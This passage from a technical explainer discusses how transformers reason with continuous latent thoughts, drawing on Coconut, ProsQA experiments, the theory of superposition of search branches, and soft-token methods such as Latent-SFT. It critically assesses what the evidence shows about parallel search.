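In the prompt, a marker token follows each arrow, and attention in the first layer copies the arrow's two ends to that marker. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every arrow that starts at a node it contains. Thought 1 contains R, A and B, so its attention divides equally between R→A, R→B and B→C. D→A gets no attention because thought 1 doesn't contain D.

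Attention then adds the nodes at the far ends of the three arrows to the thought, each with a weight of 0.19. This brings A and B to 0.77 and C to 0.19, while R stays at 0.58. The MLP sets every weight above a small threshold to 1 and the rest to 0, which also removes any small weights added by stray attention to other arrows. Normalisation then rescales the weights of the four remaining nodes to 0.5 each.

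To get an answer, the program appends an answer token. The first layer copies the last thought to it, and the second layer adds the two candidates. Before normalisation, C has a weight of 2, one from the thought and one from being a candidate. D has a weight of 1 because it is only a candidate, and R, A and B each have a weight of 1 because they are only in the thought. C has the largest weight, so greedy decoding outputs C.

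The blend never collapses in this network. Thought 2 still contains R, A and B at full strength when the network answers, and the network selects its answer by comparing that thought with the candidates.

A and B can both be reachable from R, so the nodes in a thought also aren't mutually exclusive in the way that two readings of "bank" are. They are alternatives only as the next step on a single path, which a model reasoning in text has to pick. A dead end gets the same weight as the node that leads to the answer, so the weights aren't probabilities.

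This is superposition of alternatives without feature superposition, because the node directions don't overlap. The network's width must grow in proportion to its vocabulary. Zhu and colleagues note that using nearly perpendicular directions could make the representation more compact, but the threshold would then also have to filter out interference.

### What the theorem compares

This network needs $D$ thoughts, where $D$ is the graph's diameter, the largest number of steps on a shortest path between any two connected nodes. When a transformer with a fixed number of layers reasons in writing, the best known method takes on the order of $n^2$ tokens for a graph with $n$ nodes. For a graph with 1,000 nodes and a diameter of 10, the network needs 10 thoughts, while the written method takes on the order of a million tokens.

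But $n^2$ is the number of steps the best known method takes, and nobody has proved that written reasoning needs that many. Zhu and colleagues leave this question open. They also cite Merrill and Sabharwal's result that a transformer can solve the problem without any reasoning steps if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input's length. The advantage of continuous thoughts is therefore clearest for shallow networks.

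### What trained two-layer networks do

Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer network from scratch on ProsQA puzzles that take three or four steps to solve. Its accuracy was nearly perfect with Coconut, but only about 75% with written reasoning or when it answered directly. Guessing would give 50%. A 12-layer network with written reasoning got 83%.

The written solutions in the training data contained only the correct path, so the network had to pick the right first node before it had searched the graph. A written solution could instead list every node reached so far, which would avoid the early choice but take more tokens. The experiment therefore shows that continuous thoughts do better than writing a single path, but not that they do better than written reasoning in general.

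In the trained network, the first layer copied the ends of each arrow to its marker, as in the hand-built version. The researchers measured how strongly each thought attended to different arrows in the second layer. Frontier arrows start at the nodes the search has just reached, and optimal arrows are the frontier arrows on the path to the answer.

| Average attention per arrow | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
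|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start not reachable yet | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Start reachable | 2.12 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Frontier | 2.12 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Optimal | 2.54 | 1.72 | 1.67 | 2.23 |

The hand-built network gives all reachable arrows equal attention at every step. The trained network started out close to that but then narrowed its search, and by the fourth step it gave an optimal arrow almost four times the average attention for the frontier.

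These averages are weaker evidence of breadth at the later steps. At step 2, attention to frontier arrows had a mean of 1.00 and a standard deviation of 0.96. The figures would be almost the same if the network had put all its attention on one of two frontier arrows in every puzzle, because scores of 2 and 0 have a mean and standard deviation of 1. At step 1, the standard deviation was half the mean, which fits better with attention spread over several arrows.

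The preference for the optimal path could come from the training data, which always shows that path. To test this, Zhu and colleagues trained another version on a random frontier node at each step. It was just as accurate, and its thoughts also leaned towards the optimal nodes.

### Why training on one path keeps the others

Since the training data shows a single path, it is surprising that thoughts come to contain other branches. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this with a simplified version of the two-layer network. They assume that the first layer already copies the arrows correctly, and they replace softmax attention with a linear version. What remains to be learned is a single number $\mu$, which sets how strongly a thought attends to arrows that start at its own nodes. The logit for predicting node $v$ next is then

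$$z_v = \lambda\,(m_v + \mu\, d_v), \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}$$

where $m_v$ is 1 if the thought already contains $v$ and 0 otherwise, and $d_v$ is the number of arrows that lead to $v$ from nodes in the thought. Training changes $\mu$ at a rate proportional to

$$d_{\text{correct}} - \sum_v p_v\, d_v$$

where $p_v$ is the predicted probability of node $v$. So $\mu$ rises until the average number of arrows, weighted by the predictions, equals the number that lead to the correct node.

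Suppose a thought in a ten-node graph contains R, P and Q. Arrows lead from R to P and Q, from P and Q to X, and from Q to Y. The correct next node is Y, but two arrows lead to X and only one to Y, so a larger $\mu$ raises X's probability relative to Y's. In this graph, training stops at a $\mu$ of about 1.7, where X has a probability of 27% and Y has 10%. At five times that value, the network would nearly drop the correct branch, with X at 96% and Y at less than 1%.

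If the correct node has at least as many incoming arrows as any other, $\mu$ grows without limit. Otherwise $\mu$ stays bounded and several branches keep substantial weight, because the number of incoming arrows is a poor predictor of the right path and training penalises relying on it too heavily.

In this model, a loss that accepts any reachable node discourages breadth. Zhu and colleagues analyse a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the total probability of all reachable nodes. A prediction that puts all the probability on one reachable node scores as well as an even spread, so nothing in the loss limits $\mu$, which grows indefinitely.

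The answer step can select the correct branch even when that branch has little weight. In the simplified model, a node's final logit is $\mu_A$ times its weight in the last thought, plus $\mu_R$ if it is one of the two candidates. Suppose $\mu_A = 1$ and $\mu_R = 0.5$, and the weights in the last thought are 0.6 for A, 0.2 for C and zero for D. If the candidates are C and D, the logits are 0.7 for C, 0.6 for A and 0.5 for D. C has the highest logit with a third of A's weight, but if C's weight had fallen to zero, its logit would equal D's.

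A real two-layer network behaved roughly as this theory predicts. The gap in attention logits between frontier arrows and the others rose during the first training stage and levelled off after about 125 passes through the data. The gap kept growing under a version of the loss that accepts any reachable node. The network also continued the search through third and fourth thoughts, although it had trained on no more than two. It reached 96.2% accuracy on new puzzles.

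### Fine-tuned models find a shortcut

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues tested whether Coconut models need their continuous thoughts. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and three SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters on ProsQA. Then they removed the thoughts and checked which of the two candidate answers each model gave a higher probability. GPT-2 scored 99.0% with or without them, and accuracy dropped by at most one percentage point across the four models.

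They also used the logit lens to see which categories ranked highest at each thought. In GPT-2 trained on written reasoning, the correct next category ranked highest at the early steps, and the final answer did so only at the end. In the Coconut version, the final answer ranked highest from the start. The model had apparently computed the answer while processing the question and then copied it from thought to thought.

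This fits Hao and colleagues' own comparisons, in which models trained without thoughts did almost as well. There may be exceptions, since the model was right with its thoughts and wrong without them on 17 of 500 test puzzles. On those puzzles, the final answer had only about 25–35% probability at the thoughts, so it seems to have been less settled before the model gave it.

Removing the thoughts can't rule out a search inside the layers. GPT-2 has 12 layers, and a forward pass over the question could follow several branches before producing an answer. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge that their tests don't cover this kind of reasoning. The results do show that the fine-tuned models don't need to carry alternatives from one thought to the next.

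### Training from scratch

Networks trained from scratch on a simplified version of ProsQA gave a very different result. Without its thoughts, a two-layer network's accuracy fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. At the intermediate steps, the correct next node had the highest probability, but its wrong neighbours also had substantial probability. The same happened when the network had first learned to write out its reasoning, so learning to predict single tokens doesn't by itself prevent this blend.

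The 13.8% figure is oddly low for a question with two possible answers, where guessing would give 50%. The network was probably producing something other than the two candidates, which this test would count as wrong. The test on fine-tuned models compared only the two candidates, so it couldn't detect that kind of failure. The drops of one point and 81 points may therefore not be directly comparable, although scoring alone probably doesn't explain such a large difference.

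The results also vary between training runs. Over three runs, the two-layer network averaged 96.0% with thoughts and 30.9% without. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also varied the depth, first by narrowing the deeper networks to keep the total number of parameters at about 15 million, and then with the width fixed at 768. These are averages over three runs:

| Layers | Accuracy with about 15 million parameters | Accuracy at width 768 | Width 768, thoughts removed |
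|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96.0% (width 768) | 96.0% | 30.9% |
| 4 | 91.8% (width 544) | 96.9% | 33.2% |
| 8 | 81.6% (width 384) | 83.4% | 67.9% |
| 12 | 72.4% (width 320) | 71.7% | 54.4% |

Most of the decline in the first column seems to come from the added layers rather than the lost width. The 12-layer network did no better at width 768 than at width 320, and the 8-layer network gained less than two points from doubling its width. These results weaken the paper's conclusion, drawn from the first column, that width matters more than depth.

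Networks with a fixed, small number of layers provide better evidence that width matters. With two layers, accuracy rose from 64.9% at width 64 to 75.4% at 256 and 91.6% at 384. Adding layers didn't make up for a lack of width, since a 12-layer network of width 64 still scored only 68.3%.

The narrow networks may have failed because of a bottleneck in computation, since storage alone probably doesn't explain the failure. The puzzles have about 28 nodes and the vocabulary has 40 tokens, so 64 dimensions are enough to give every token its own direction. But the hand-built network needs separate space for the current thought and for both ends of an arrow, which takes at least 120 dimensions for this vocabulary. The researchers also used eight attention heads throughout, which split the width between them, so at width 64 each head has only 8 dimensions in which to match a thought against the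 arrows.

The last column of the table also complicates the paper's claim that extra depth doesn't lead to shortcuts. Removing the thoughts lowered the eight-layer network's score by only about 15 points, compared with 65 for the two-layer network. In the appendix, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues themselves say the deeper networks can extract the answer without thoughts. A network seems to rely on its thoughts most when it is too shallow to solve the puzzle in one pass.

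### Does spread-out probability show parallel search?

Probability spread over several neighbours doesn't show that a network is searching them in parallel. A model that writes out its reasoning also spreads probability over several options just before the program samples a token, but then follows only one path.

The collapse in accuracy without thoughts doesn't show that the thoughts carried several paths either, because a network would also fail if researchers deleted thoughts that carried only one.

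The accuracy of the two-layer networks is better evidence. Networks of the same size that wrote out one path, or answered directly, solved only about 75% of the puzzles. If continuous thoughts also carried just one path, the network would have to pick the right first node just as early, and its accuracy should be similar. The thoughts must therefore carry more, and the attention pattern at the first step suggests they carry the other branches.

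The five-node graph allows more direct tests. If a researcher removes B from thought 1 in the hand-built network, thought 2 contains R, A and B but not C, so C and D tie at the answer step. Removing A instead changes nothing, because the arrow from R adds A again at the next step. A trained network that works the same way should make errors after B is removed but not after A is removed.

That would show that the network uses the correct branch, but a network that carried only that branch would behave the same way. One could test whether it also keeps the other branches by leaving the thoughts unchanged and replacing the candidates C and D with A and D just before the answer. The hand-built network would answer A, because A is still in the last thought. A network that had kept only the path from R through B to C would have no basis for choosing A over D.

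### Supervising the thoughts directly

In Coconut, the training signal reaches the thoughts only through the text that follows them. Newer methods such as CODI also give the thoughts their own targets. CODI trains a model to give the right answer and to match, at particular steps, the internal vectors of a teacher that writes out its reasoning. According to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which compares CODI with Coconut, matching the teacher encourages the thoughts to take on the step-by-step structure of the written solution. A target based on one written solution does not obviously encourage the model to represent a second one.

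In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) explicitly aim to blend several lines of reasoning. They found that in Llama-3.2-1B, the last layer's vectors lie in a very different region from the token embeddings, so using them as input gives the model something unfamiliar. Their method, Latent-SFT, therefore uses soft tokens, as Soft Thinking does.

An encoder, which starts as a copy of the language model, first produces the target blends. The researchers cut a written solution into segments and insert a placeholder after each one. The encoder turns its vector at each placeholder into probabilities over the vocabulary, which serve as the weights of a soft token. The language model then has to predict the remaining segments and the answer from the question and the soft tokens so far, without access to the earlier written steps, so the soft tokens have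 to keep the information required for the rest of the solution.

In a second phase, the language model learns to produce these blends. Its loss adds the distance between its predicted probabilities and the target weights to the usual loss on the answer. Deng and colleagues report that, on six maths benchmarks, the method beats ordinary fine-tuning on written solutions, with reasoning 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter. They also conclude that the soft tokens hold several reasoning paths rather than just compressing one.

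The training targets make it hard to show that the model carries alternatives. Each soft token is a weighted blend of tokens that summarises part of one written solution, so a spread-out blend can contain several pieces of the same step. A soft token with weights of 0.4 on "12", 0.3 on "times" and 0.3 on "5" has high entropy, but it describes a single calculation. It would hold alternatives only if it also encoded another way to solve the problem.

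The training noise also makes the blends more even. Deng and colleagues perturb the targets with Gumbel noise so that the model doesn't memorise them exactly; Wu and colleagues added the same kind of noise to Soft Thinking. With Deng and colleagues' setting of $\tau = 1$, a target of 90% on one word and 10% on another becomes, on average, about 82% and 18%. A model that minimised this loss would predict the flatter blend even if the encoder had found no second line of reasoning, so high entropy in the learned soft tokens isn't enough to show that they hold more than one.
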